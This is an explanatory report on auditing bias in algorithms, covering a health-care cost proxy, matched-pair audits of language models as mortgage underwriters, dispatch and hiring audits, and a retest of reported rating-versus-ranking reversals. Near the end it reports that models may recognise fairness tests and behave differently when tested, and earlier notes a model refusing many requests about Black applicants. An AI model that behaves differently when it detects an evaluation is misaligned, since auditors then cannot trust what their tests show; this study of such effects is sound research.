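The hospital accepts 75 white patients and 25 Black patients. The model passes every test in the COMPAS dispute if an auditor checks it against spending. It is calibrated and has no false positives or false negatives in either group, which is possible because the impossibility theorems don't apply to perfect prediction. The auditor would attribute the whole raw gap of 50 percentage points to a difference in base rates, since 75 per cent of white patients and 25 per cent of Black patients cost $8,000 or more. But among patients with four or five conditions, the hospital accepts all 50 white patients and none of the Black ones.

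In the real data, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, or $1,144 less when the researchers held the specific conditions constant. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues list barriers to care that insured patients can still face, such as transport, work and child care. They also cite evidence of mistrust and of discrimination by doctors. In one randomised trial, Black patients accepted more preventive care when their doctor was Black.

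### What other targets achieved

The researchers trained three new models on the same patients and kinds of information, again without race, and changed only the outcome each one predicted. "Avoidable cost" means spending on emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Outcome predicted | Black share | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
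|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

When the model predicted illness instead of total cost, the share of selected patients who were Black nearly doubled. The selected group's share of spending was about a quarter lower, and its share of illness was 40 per cent higher.

Different base rates of illness could explain part of the difference between 4.8 and 3.8 conditions, but they cannot explain why the Black share changed so much between the new models, because the patients and the available information were the same for each. Base rates matter because any imperfect score overstates some people's illness and understates others'. If one group is sicker overall, more of its members at any given score will be people whose illness the score understates, so the group will be sicker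 at equal scores even if the score makes the same kinds of mistake for everyone.

The 26.7 per cent is a better guide to what a replacement model could achieve than the simulation's 46.5 per cent. The simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which are not available when a model makes its predictions, and it replaced white patients only with Black patients, never with sicker white patients. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) attributes the rise to 46.5 per cent to replacing cost with a closer measure of need. This overstates what the original researchers' replacement model achieved.

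Doctors' judgment did little to correct the score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made the share 18.3 per cent, and the difference from actual enrolment could easily be chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health among those with similar scores would have made it 26.9 per cent.

The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. A new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. The model's inputs and training process stayed the same, so most of the bias came from the choice of target.

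### Choosing the outcome to hold constant

The case suggests that auditors should condition on a base rate only if it measures what the decision is about. Holding spending constant shows whether a hospital treats equally expensive patients alike, but the programme was for patients with complex health needs. Calibration and equal error rates cannot reveal the difference between spending and need, just as they could not show whether COMPAS predicted crime or only arrests. Loftus, Russell and colleagues made the general point in a 2018 paper that Stoyanovich and Wood reprint in the course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*.

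Cost was a defensible choice, because one aim of the programme was to save money and the patients with the highest future costs might have gained the most from it. Obermeyer and colleagues reply that these programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, and can increase spending on primary care and help at home. Avoidable cost would therefore have suited even the financial aim better than total cost. The hospital wanted to know how much each patient would benefit, and illness is also only a proxy for that, since the sickest patients may not be the ones a nurse can help most.

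For some decisions, cost is close to the right outcome to predict. Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers older people, pays private plans more for members who are likely to need expensive care. Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* explains that the payment formula predicts each member's spending so that plans have less reason to avoid costly patients. An auditor checking whether the payments cover a plan's likely costs should compare them with spending. But if past spending on some groups is low because they could not get care, payments based on accurate spending predictions can keep it low. A study covered in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Medicare Study Shows Fair Payments for Diverse Populations Are Possible* (2025) found that changes to the formula could reduce disparities without disrupting the payment system.

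An auditor can look for a badly chosen outcome in several ways:

1. Write down the purpose of the decision before looking at the model's results, and explain why the recorded outcome represents it. Ragnedda and Ruiu want every audit to do this, because an audit that starts after an institution has chosen the target can certify an unequal policy.
2. Compare groups with the same score on a second outcome, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with chronic conditions.
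3. Include an outcome that depends less on access. A diagnosis requires a doctor to notice the illness, while a blood test measures it directly, although only in patients who get the test.
4. Retrain the model on another outcome with the same inputs, and see whether the selected group changes.
5. Calculate how much misrecording would erase the gap, or create one where the records show none.

The last check is a *sensitivity analysis*. Kusner and Loftus recommend it in a 2020 comment on the health-care score, which Stoyanovich and Wood also reprint, for influences that researchers can't observe directly. Suppose that hospital records capture a share *k* of a group's illness, so that true illness is recorded illness divided by *k*. Then

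true ratio between groups = recorded ratio × (*k* for white patients / *k* for Black patients)

At the 97th percentile, the ratio of Black patients' recorded illness to white patients' is 4.8/3.8, or 1.26. For the true ratio to be 1, the records would have to capture white patients' illness only 79 per cent as completely as Black patients'. It is more likely that the records miss more of Black patients' illness, because Black patients made fewer outpatient visits (4.3 a year against 4.9) despite being sicker, which gave doctors fewer routine chances to diagnose them. The true gap may well be larger than the recorded one.

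The formula also shows how Black and white patients with equal spending can differ in how ill they are. Black patients' spending averaged $8,442. Their illness would suggest $1,801 more, or $10,243, so their spending was about 18 per cent lower than expected. If spending rises in proportion to illness, Black patients are about 21 per cent sicker than white patients with the same spending. This estimate is rough because the average shortfall may not apply at every score.

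### When treatment changes the outcome

Even an outcome that measures the right thing can mislead an auditor if the score has already affected it. In the bail data, outcomes were missing for people the judges detained. In medicine the outcome is usually recorded, but a high score may have prompted a treatment that changed it.

*A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance in Clinical Risk* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) describes how treatment can make an accurate model appear to overestimate risk. Suppose that 1,000 white and 1,000 Black patients all have a 40 per cent risk of a medical crisis, and a model correctly gives them all a score of 40. Treatment halves the risk, but the hospital treats white patients more often.

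| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 800 | 200 |
| – have a crisis | 160 | 40 |
| Not treated | 200 | 800 |
| – have a crisis | 80 | 320 |
| Overall rate of crises | 24% | 36% |

The scores are right for both groups, and the inequality is in the treatment. But an auditor who compared the scores with these rates would conclude that the model overstates white patients' risk by 16 points and Black patients' risk by only 4. Retraining the model on these records could make matters worse, because it would give white patients lower scores when treatment had protected them, and the hospital might then stop treating them.

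Neher and Wolfson propose comparing the score with the outcome each patient would have had without the treatment. In the table, the untreated patients show what that outcome would be, since 40 per cent of them have a crisis in each group. This works because the example assumes that treated and untreated patients were equally at risk. In practice, doctors tend to treat the patients they are most worried about, so untreated patients are often healthier.

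The framework therefore uses two statistical models. One predicts the outcome of untreated patients from their characteristics, and the other predicts who gets treated. The combined estimate is *doubly robust*, meaning it is reliable in large samples if either model is correct. It still requires that every kind of patient has some chance of going untreated, and that the records include everything that affects both treatment and outcome. If doctors act on an impression they never write down, the estimate can be wrong.

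Neher and Wolfson demonstrated the method on a heart-attack trial from the early 1990s, where random assignment to treatment avoids that problem. They used data from 30,510 patients who received one of two clot-dissolving drugs, and treated the outcome under one drug as the baseline. Six models that predicted death within 30 days had similar overall accuracy, but each was noticeably inaccurate for some subgroups. One model understated the risk for a group of 5,013 patients outside the United States and overstated it for 5,993 American patients without certain signs of severe illness. Neher and Wolfson call such differences a sign of unequal performance, and say that whether they are unfair depends on how a hospital uses the model.

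Obermeyer and colleagues faced the same difficulty, because the care programme could have improved the health of the high-scoring patients they were studying. They ran several checks and ruled out a large effect of the programme on their health measures.

### Practice since the study

Hospitals now check their models for bias more often. In *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) report from a national survey that 71 per cent of US hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, up from 66 per cent a year earlier. Among hospitals using it, the share that tested all or most of their models for bias rose from 44 to 57 per cent. Another 17 per cent tested some or a few. About 87 per cent used predictive models to identify high-risk outpatients, the kind of task the 2019 study examined.

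Models bought from outside developers may get less scrutiny. Hospitals that developed their own models and had more money were more likely to test models for accuracy and bias than hospitals that relied on outside developers, according to research summarised by the University of Minnesota School of Public Health. The survey figures do not show which outcomes hospitals used in their tests, or how many models still predict cost. A hospital that had tested the original score against spending could have reported that it checked for bias and found almost none.

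A 2024 US federal regulation prohibits health-care providers and certain other organisations from discriminating by race, sex, age or disability through "patient care decision support tools", according to a summary by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, *10 Takeaways From Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Protections*. In October 2025 a federal court struck down the regulation's provisions on gender identity, but not its section on decision tools. The rest of the regulation remains in force, according to a government notice in the Federal Register (2026).

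## Loan applications identical except for race

The bail and health-care studies depended on recorded outcomes, which can be missing or measure the wrong thing. A matched-pair audit doesn't need outcomes, because any consistent difference between a model's answers to the two cases comes from the change of group. But the size of the difference depends on where the application falls on the model's response curve, and the audit can't show whether the model is using a group average that is accurate.

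### What a matched pair holds equal

The two applications are identical in everything the model reads except the signal of race. Invented applicants never repay or default, so the audit can't show whether the two are equal in risk. If Black and white borrowers with the same file really defaulted at different rates, a model that treated them differently might be predicting accurately, and the audit would find the same gap as for a model whose bias had no basis in default rates.

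Comparing the pair also fails to detect any bias that does not depend on the detail the auditor changes. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, describe a model that deletes names and pronouns before it rates job applicants. Changing the name would have no effect, so the model would pass, even if the rest of the file revealed the applicant's race and influenced the rating. This could easily happen, because language models could still infer race and gender accurately after the researchers removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs from real applications for teaching jobs in Texas.

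In a matched-pair hiring audit, eight models generally rated the same application slightly higher with a female or minority name than with a male or white one. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models* reports a similar result for 11 models. The mortgage experiments found gaps in the opposite direction, although they and the eight-model audit both included GPT-3.5. A matched-pair result therefore applies to the task the auditor tested, and an employer can't rely on a lender's audit of the same model.

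### Language models as mortgage underwriters

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, started with 1,000 real mortgage applications that American lenders reported to the government in 2022. The public records leave out credit scores, so the researchers gave each application scores of 640 (fair), 715 (good) and 790 (very good). They combined each score with the label "Black" or "white", which made six versions of each application and 6,000 requests in total.

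Each request listed the loan amount, property value, income, state and race, along with two measures of risk, the ratio of the borrower's debts to income and the ratio of the loan to the home's value. The model had to approve or deny the loan and choose an interest rate from 3 to 10 per cent in half-point steps. Each version of an application was in a separate request, so the model could not compare them.

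The main model, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than white applicants with the same file, and its interest rates for them were 0.35 percentage points higher. Both gaps were larger for riskier applicants, such as those with lower credit scores, heavy debts or small deposits. At a credit score of 654, the approval gap was 13.3 points and the interest gap was 0.47 points. On an average loan, that difference in interest would cost a borrower about $35,700 over 30 years.

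Bowen and colleagues express these gaps as differences in credit score. A white applicant's score would have to fall by about 120 points to lower the chance of approval as much as the label "Black" did, but by only about 30 points to raise the interest rate as much. The first figure is so large partly because credit scores had little effect on GPT-4 Turbo's loan approvals. A drop of 61 points lowered approvals by only 4.3 percentage points, so even a modest racial gap corresponds to many points.

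All eight models in the study, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, gave Black applicants higher interest rates than white applicants. Five also approved Black applicants less often. One of the five, Claude 3 Opus, answered only 74 per cent of requests about Black applicants but nearly all of those about white ones, so its approval gap of 9.8 points covers only the requests it answered. Developers released these models in 2023 and 2024 and have since replaced them, so the sizes of the gaps are out of date, but how the gaps varied with risk still helps in interpreting newer audits.

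Lenders rarely tell a model an applicant's race, so the researchers also tried subtler signals. When they replaced the race label with a typically Black or white name, the approval gap shrank to 1.3 points and the interest gap to 0.10 points. With only the city given, the interest gap was 0.06 points and there was no clear difference in approvals. These signals are more realistic but harder to interpret, because a name or a city can also suggest income and class.

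Adding the sentence "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question closed GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap and cut the interest gap from 0.35 to 0.14 points. Telling the model to obey fair-lending laws removed only about 70 per cent of the approval gap and 30 per cent of the interest gap.

Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, are more sceptical of such instructions, which they worry may mask a bias without removing its source. They tested five models from 2024 whose inner workings researchers can inspect, using requests that gave little more than a credit score and a race. In the model whose results they show in detail, Black applicants with scores below 600 generally got higher interest rates than white applicants, and the gap shrank above 650. For a lender that always uses the same instruction, any gap remaining in the answers matters more than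 the source of the bias. But the worry is reasonable if staff can reword the request, because the gap could then return.

### Why the gap varied with risk

One explanation for the larger gaps is that GPT-4 Turbo was more prejudiced against risky Black applicants than against safe ones. But a model with exactly the same lean against every Black applicant would also produce larger gaps for some than for others. Suppose that the label "Black" always lowers the log-odds of approval by 0.5:

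| Chance of approval, white | Chance of approval, Black | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 97% | 1.3 |
| 90% | 85% | 5.5 |
| 50% | 38% | 12.2 |
| 10% | 6% | 3.7 |
| 2% | 1% | 0.8 |

The lean is the same in every row, but ceiling and floor effects shrink the visible gap near the ends of the scale. The gap is more than nine times as large in the middle as in the top row. GPT-4 Turbo approved 91 per cent of applications, so nearly all of its decisions were near the ceiling. Its riskier applicants were closer to the middle of the curve, where the same lean produces the largest gap.

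How much of the pattern does this explain? The coefficients that Bowen and colleagues report, together with the overall approval rate, imply roughly these figures:

| Credit score | Approved, white | Approved, Black | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 654 | 93% | 80% | 13.3 | 1.3 |
| 715 | 95% | 87% | 8.5 | 1.1 |
| 776 | 97% | 93% | 3.7 | 0.9 |

In percentage points, the gap is 3.6 times as large for the riskiest applicants as for the safest. In log-odds it is only about 1.4 times as large, so the shape of the logistic curve accounts for most of the variation. It probably doesn't account for all of it, because the researchers got the same qualitative pattern when they repeated their analysis with a logistic model, which works in log-odds.

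The interest rates also suggest that some of the variation is real. The racial gap in rates roughly doubled, from about 0.24 percentage points at a credit score of 776 to 0.47 at 654, and interest rates have no ceiling at 100 per cent. However, the model could not set a rate below 3 per cent. The safest white applicants were probably already within a point of that minimum, which may have narrowed the gap at high scores.

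A model might really give race more weight when the rest of the application looks weak. To show this, an auditor first has to rule out the shape of the scale as the source of the pattern, because a ceiling, like the end of a rating scale, can create a false interaction between race and risk.

### What a flat end can hide

Meta's larger Llama 3 model approved about 99 per cent of applications and showed no clear racial gap in approvals. The smaller model approved every application, so it could not have shown a gap. Both nevertheless gave Black applicants higher interest rates, which an auditor who checked only approvals would have missed.

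When nearly every answer is the same, a gap of zero is weak evidence of how the model would treat a borderline case. An auditor can add applications that the model approves about half the time, or ask for an answer with finer steps, such as an interest rate. Reporting each group's approval rate also helps, since a reader will interpret a one-point gap between 98 and 97 per cent differently from one between 51 and 50.

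Reporting a gap in percentage points shows its consequences, which a regulator or an applicant needs to know. Among 1,000 Black applicants with a score of 654, for example, a gap of 13.3 points means 133 additional refusals. Log-odds are better for checking whether a model is equally biased in safe and risky cases, or for comparing a lenient model with a strict one.

Log-odds can also make a trivial difference look large. Raising the approval rate from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent increases the log-odds by 2.3, more than four times the lean in the example above, but affects fewer than one applicant in 1,000. If a model approves everybody, the log-odds are undefined. An audit that covers a wide range of cases should therefore report both measures, along with the approval rates behind them.

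The auditor should convert each application's approval probability to log-odds before averaging the shifts, because averaging the probabilities first can understate the lean. Suppose half of a lender's applications have a 98 per cent chance of approval and the other half have a 2 per cent chance. A lean of 0.5 in log-odds against every applicant would lower the average only from 50 to 49 per cent. That is a shift of 0.04 in log-odds, about a twelfth of the actual lean. The figures for GPT-4 Turbo above come from group averages, so they are only a rough guide to its lean in individual cases.

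### A study that found no gap

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, measured how strongly a model leaned toward approving or denying each mortgage application. They wrote 1,500 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the applicant had a typically Black or a typically white name, and gave them to Gemma 3, a Google model with 12 billion parameters. The model had to answer with one of two letters, one meaning "approve" and the other "deny". A language model gives every possible next word or letter an internal score, and the score for the "approve" letter minus the score for the "deny" letter is the log-odds of approval.

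Gemma approved 27.27 per cent of the applications with white names and 27.13 per cent of those with Black names. The decisions differed in only 22 pairs, with 12 favouring the white name and 10 the Black one. The true gap, estimated from these counts, is probably between −0.5 and 0.7 points, a range that excludes a gap as large as the 1.3 points GPT-4 Turbo showed for names.

Gemma refused nearly three-quarters of the applications, many of them with very low credit scores. Racial bias would hardly change the decisions on such weak applications, so equal approval rates alone could have been misleading here too. But the log-odds of approval did not differ by race either, so the high refusal rate was not hiding a gap. Two other models of similar size, from Meta and the Chinese company Alibaba, also treated the names equally on both measures.

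This is good evidence that these three models did not use the names when they answered this request, but it doesn't show that newer models in general have stopped discriminating. The three models are small, and the study never stated race outright. In the earlier experiments, stating race produced much larger gaps than names did. Tripathy and Buckmann found that information about race remained inside the models and could change their decisions under other conditions, so a lender that changes the request should repeat the audit.

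### Emergency calls

*Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, described near the start of this report, found the same pattern on a different scale. It measured each gap as the shift in the average priority level when only the demographic cue changed. Ignoring direction, the average gap was 0.015 of a level for the six calls about violence in progress and 0.207 for the other nine. None of the 34 gaps of half a level or more came from the calls about violence.

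This curve flattened below the top of the scale, at "DELTA", the fourth of five levels. The instructions reserved DELTA for violence that was happening or had just happened, and the models gave that rating to the violent calls. The top level, "ECHO", was for dangers that need specialists who would not normally attend, and fewer than 0.01 per cent of calls receive it in real dispatching. A rule in the instructions had therefore created the plateau, and the answers still had room to move up or down. A small bias could raise or lower a model's assessment of the danger without changing the level it chose. An auditor could look for such a bias by recording how likely the model was to choose each level, instead of only the level it chose.

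The plateau explains why the gaps vanished in the violent calls, but a fixed lean for or against a group can't explain the differences among the ambiguous ones, because it would have shifted the priority in the same direction every time. In English, a sign that the suspect was Muslim raised the average priority by 0.39 of a level when he had left a bag in a subway station, but lowered it by 0.23 when he was loitering near a monument. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered the priority of the monument call by 1.67 levels. When a caller reported that a man had followed them home, describing him as Black lowered the average priority by 0.22 of a level.

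The figure of 0.207 also overstates the systematic bias somewhat, because it averages the sizes of the gaps and ignores their direction. Chance differences therefore count as gaps, and they are larger where a model's answers vary more. The direction of the gap in each scenario is more informative, because chance differences tend to cancel out when direction is taken into account.

### When the average is true

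A lender might defend treating identical files differently by pointing to earlier borrowers' default rates. Suppose that among people with a certain file, 10 per cent of white borrowers and 14 per cent of Black borrowers default, and that the lender loses money on anyone whose risk is above 12 per cent. If the lender acts on these averages, it will approve every white applicant with that file and refuse every Black one. Economists call this statistical discrimination, in contrast to *taste-based discrimination*, in which a decision-maker gives up profit to avoid dealing with a group.

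The argument for allowing statistical discrimination is that it uses true information. A lender that ignored race would make loans it expected to lose money on, and other customers might have to cover the losses. Many people accept similar reasoning when insurers charge young drivers more. Ignoring a group's average can also be unfair to its members, as it was to women scored by COMPAS.

The first objection to refusing the Black applicants is that 86 per cent of them would have repaid. They have the same file as the white applicants whom the lender approved, and they can't improve their chances because they can't change their race. Refusing them also denies them the chance to build wealth and a repayment record. This may help to keep the group's default rate high, in which case the lender's prediction stays accurate partly because the lender acts on it.

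US law makes no exception for accurate averages of this kind. Bowen and colleagues explain that mortgage lenders collect data on race so that they and others can check lending decisions afterwards, but lenders may not use it to make those decisions. Someone who cares only about predicting defaults will see a drawback in this rule, which someone who thinks people should be judged on their own finances will accept. Better data on default rates would not settle their disagreement.

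Data can settle whether the average is true. The researchers matched another 1,000 mortgages from 2022 to records that included the borrowers' actual credit scores and whether they later fell at least 30 days behind on payments. Slides by Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026), which have the same title as the paper, give the differences between Black and white borrowers. The last column compares borrowers with similar credit scores, debts and deposits.

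| Black minus white | All borrowers | Similar finances |
|---|---|---|
| Fell behind on payments | +1.1 points | −2.5 points |
| Interest, real lenders | +0.15 points | +0.03 points |
| Interest, GPT-4 Turbo, race not stated | +0.30 points | +0.06 points |
| Interest, GPT-4 Turbo, race stated | +0.68 points | +0.43 points |

Real lenders charged Black borrowers more on average, but hardly any more than white borrowers with similar finances. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) similarly found that applicants' observable risk explains most of the racial gap in refusals. GPT-4 Turbo behaved much like the real lenders when the request didn't state the borrower's race. Stating it widened the gap between borrowers with similar finances by about 0.37 points, almost the same as the 0.35 in the matched-pair experiment.

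Bowen and colleagues conclude that the model's gap was unlikely to maximise a lender's profit and may reflect some animus, because Black borrowers did not fall behind on payments more often. This evidence is imprecise because the sample probably contained only 50 or 60 Black borrowers. The true difference in late payments between borrowers with similar finances could be anywhere from about −11 to +6 points.

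The model's treatment of credit scores helps in judging whether a true average difference in late payment could justify the gap. A typical drop in credit score was associated with a late-payment rate 7.2 percentage points higher, and the model charged 0.49 percentage points more interest for it. At that rate, charging Black borrowers an extra 0.43 points would make sense if they fell behind about 6 points more often than white borrowers with similar finances. A difference that large is at the very top of the plausible range, so the data are evidence against this explanation but do not firmly rule it out. The data also cover only approved loans, and Black and white applicants may have had to meet different standards to be approved.

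### Who is likely to be chosen and who should be

A model can describe an inequality correctly without recommending it. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya et al., 2026) tested whether models make this distinction, using 697 scenarios from hiring, housing, education, criminal justice, customer service and content moderation. Each scenario describes two people with identical qualifications, one from a historically privileged group, usually a white man, and one from a marginalised group, such as a Black working-class woman. The researchers asked six models which person was likely to get the better outcome, and separately which outcome each person should get.

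They then calculated how often a model treated the two people equally when deciding, and subtracted how often it did so when predicting. A model that always predicted a difference and never recommended one would score 1, and a model that gave equal answers to both questions would score 0. The table gives the shares of equal answers for two of the six areas, and the average score for all six:

| Model | Customer service, predicting | Customer service, deciding | Hiring, predicting | Hiring, deciding | Average score |
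|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17% | 100% | 26% | 41% | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2% | 100% | 3% | 15% | 0.52 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 24% | 100% | 10% | 3% | 0.43 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 7% | 99% | 8% | 55% | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-32B | 42% | 99% | 89% | 65% | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 56% | −0.14 |

In customer service, all six models almost always recommended equal treatment, but most predicted that the privileged person would get better service. Those models could therefore describe a disparity without recommending it. GPT-5.5 predicted equal treatment every time, perhaps out of caution. That is a poor answer to a question about what usually happens in places where discrimination is well documented.

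The hiring results are harder to interpret because the request for a decision told the model that it had to select one candidate, so it could give an equal answer only by declining to choose. This instruction accounts for most of GPT-5.5's negative score. Without it, the model's average rose to 0.02, and the averages for the two Claude models rose to 0.72 and 0.76. The question's wording also affects the scores. In a simplified version of the test, removing the word "likely" from the request for a prediction lowered GPT-OSS's score from 0.51 to 0.06.

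The benchmark doesn't check whether the predictions are accurate. Predictions about hiring also differ from default rates because they concern how employers behave, not how well candidates would do the job. A model that recommended a white man because employers tend to prefer white men would be copying their discrimination, and the recommendation couldn't be defended on the grounds that he was likely to perform better.

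Bhargava and colleagues count equal treatment as the right decision but acknowledge that some people would favour the marginalised candidate when qualifications are equal, so they also recorded which candidate a model chose when it did choose one. In the main test, the privileged candidate was always listed first. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked that candidate in 84 per cent of the hiring scenarios where it made a choice, which may reflect the list order rather than demographic bias.

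When the researchers reversed the order, Sonnet picked the marginalised candidate, now listed first, about 95 per cent of the time. All six models tended to favour whoever came first. With the two orders averaged, all six leaned towards the marginalised candidate in hiring. Although the candidates in every pair had identical qualifications, the original fixed order had reversed the apparent direction of Sonnet's bias.

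Sonnet's preference for the first candidate was also strong enough to push its choice rates towards 0 or 100 per cent, where a demographic preference is hard to see. Averaged over both orders, Sonnet chose the marginalised candidate about 56 per cent of the time. If the effects of position and group add up in log-odds, the same figures imply that it would have chosen that candidate about two-thirds of the time without a position preference. Auditors using pairs of candidates should therefore run every pair in both orders and convert the results to log-odds before separating the two effects.

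## A reported switch of bias between rating and ranking

An auditor can show a model matched applications one at a time or side by side, and audits of the same models have reached different conclusions about bias. Rozado (2026) describes a study in which language models chose the résumé with a female name more often when comparing two, but rated men and women almost equally when they saw one résumé at a time. The gap between men and women can differ between choices and ratings even when the bias is the same, so these results alone don't show that bias depends on the form of the question. If it does, an employer might be able to remove it by changing how it asks.

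### Ranking appeals for aid

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested whether the form of the question could explain why audits contradict each other. Lukk wrote 75 short appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, modelled on GoFundMe crowdfunding campaigns. Adding names typical of four racial groups and two genders produced 600 versions. Fourteen models rated the priority of single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked appeals in sets of two to five, and divided $10,000 among the appeals in each set.

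The table compares each group with white claimants. A minus sign means lower priority.

| Claimants | Rating (points) | Ranking (places) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.09 | no clear difference |
| Hispanic | +0.06 | −0.044 |
| Asian | +0.05 | −0.067 |

Only Asian claimants clearly went from an advantage in rating to a penalty in ranking, and even for them, the interval around the rating advantage barely excludes zero. The ranking penalty for Hispanic claimants could be due to chance, and Black claimants' rating advantage disappeared in ranking but did not reverse. All these effects are small; an Asian claimant lost the equivalent of one place in every 15 rankings. The stated cause of need mattered much more. Someone whose need had an outside cause, such as a layoff, received $469 more on average than someone who had caused it, for instance by quitting a job.

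When the appeals in a set were identical except for the names, nearly all the models gave everyone the same amount of money. Lukk also built sets in which each claimant had a different story but no race got better stories overall. In those sets, the typical model split the money equally in only 2 per cent of the racial comparisons, and the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. Lukk concludes that audits with obvious matched pairs understate bias, perhaps because models detect that they are tests.

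Part of this rise may be due to chance because the averages ignore the direction of each gap, as in the audit of emergency calls. Comparing two sets of white names in the same way would show how large a gap chance alone usually produces.

### The retest

Vohra and Ravikiran used their 40,726 requests to test whether the reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They took 12 applications from each field, combined each with 40 names, and gave them to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated single applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked sets of four, with ties allowed. In the main ranking test, the applications in a set differed in quality, and each race appeared equally often at every quality level and in every position.

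Before collecting data, the researchers chose to test mainly whether the gap between Black and white names in hiring changed between rating and ranking. Choosing the main test in advance matters because a study with several groups, fields and formats has many chances to find a reversal by luck. The gap changed by 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.15 to 0.17. The test found no reversal but could not exclude a small one.

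They also planned 36 comparisons, covering four groups (Black, Hispanic, Asian and female applicants) in three fields and three formats. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, about two would look significant even if the models had no bias. None was significant after a correction for the number of tests.

The models may still have a small bias in ratings. They rated Black applicants 0.047 points higher than white applicants in hiring, about half of Lukk's figure, and 0.045 points higher in lending. The hiring advantage appeared in four of the five models. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that a small, consistent advantage would fit these results. When they turned on reasoning in two of the models, the advantage fell from 0.075 to 0.009 points.

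### When finding nothing is informative

When an audit finds no bias, there may be none, or the audit may be too weak to detect it. Vohra and Ravikiran used *planted controls* to check how well their audit could detect bias. They added disparities of known size to the triage rankings and ran their usual analysis on the altered data.

| Planted disparity | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
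| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates were close to the planted values, but only the two largest were clearly different from zero. These controls show that the analysis would detect a disparity several times larger than Lukk's ranking penalty, but not one of the same size.

An *equivalence test* is better suited to small effects. An ordinary test checks whether the data rule out a gap of zero, while an equivalence test checks whether they rule out a gap as large as a chosen margin. Vohra and Ravikiran set their margins at Lukk's largest published gaps, 0.090 points for rating and 0.067 places for ranking. A result passes if every value in its 90 per cent interval is closer to zero than the margin.

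The first hiring rankings failed this test because their interval extended to a gap of 0.174 places. The researchers then added 12,000 ranked applications. The combined estimate was 0.008 places with a standard error of 0.027, so the interval extended to 0.008 + 1.64 × 0.027, or 0.052 places, which is within the margin. The hiring ratings also passed, but narrowly. Their interval extended to 0.084 points, so the true advantage could be almost as large as the one Lukk reported.

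For rankings, the audit rules out gaps larger than the margin only in hiring. The smallest gaps it could reliably detect were 0.132 places in lending and 0.232 in triage, both well above the margin.

A more serious limitation is that the main test and the precise ranking result both compare Black applicants with white ones, while Lukk's clearest ranking penalty was for Asian claimants. For Asian applicants in hiring, the change between formats was −0.02 standard deviations, but the interval, from −0.29 to 0.24, is far too wide to exclude an effect as small as Lukk's. The retest is therefore good evidence that Black applicants do not face a ranking penalty of the published size in hiring, but it leaves the finding about Asian claimants largely untested in these fields.

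The ranking instructions may also matter. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties, but they say earlier audits forced models to rank every application without ties. If a model would otherwise tie two applications, it has to separate them, and a slight preference for certain names could decide the order. Vohra and Ravikiran also ran Lukk's original appeals on their five models. The differences were in the same directions as his, with Black claimants 0.193 points higher in ratings and Asian claimants 0.064 places lower in rankings, but both could be due to chance. The reversal may be specific to those appeals, though the evidence for that is weak.

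The retest does help explain why models divided money equally between appeals that differed only in race or gender. Vohra and Ravikiran's models also tied every set of applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. The simplest explanation is that models treat applications equally when nothing relevant separates them. Lukk thought the equal splits were specific to race and gender, because models divided the money unequally when only the cause of need differed. But a cause of need, unlike most hobbies, can be a reason to treat people differently.

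The models may also have recognised the test. When the researchers asked what a request was for, the models described 89 per cent of the otherwise identical sets as fairness tests, whether the difference was race or a hobby. For sets that varied in quality as well as race, the figure was 2 per cent. When the question listed "a test of fairness" as a possible answer, that figure rose to 70 per cent, but the figure for similar sets with no racial difference also rose, to 74 per cent. Listing the answer had apparently led the models to choose it.

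### An error caught inside the retest

Vohra and Ravikiran also reworded the rating instruction to see whether the wording affected bias. Using a statistical model, they estimated that Black applicants were rated 0.32 points lower than white applicants under one new wording, but that the difference was only 0.01 points under another. An auditor could easily have concluded that changing a few words in the instruction can create or remove racial bias.

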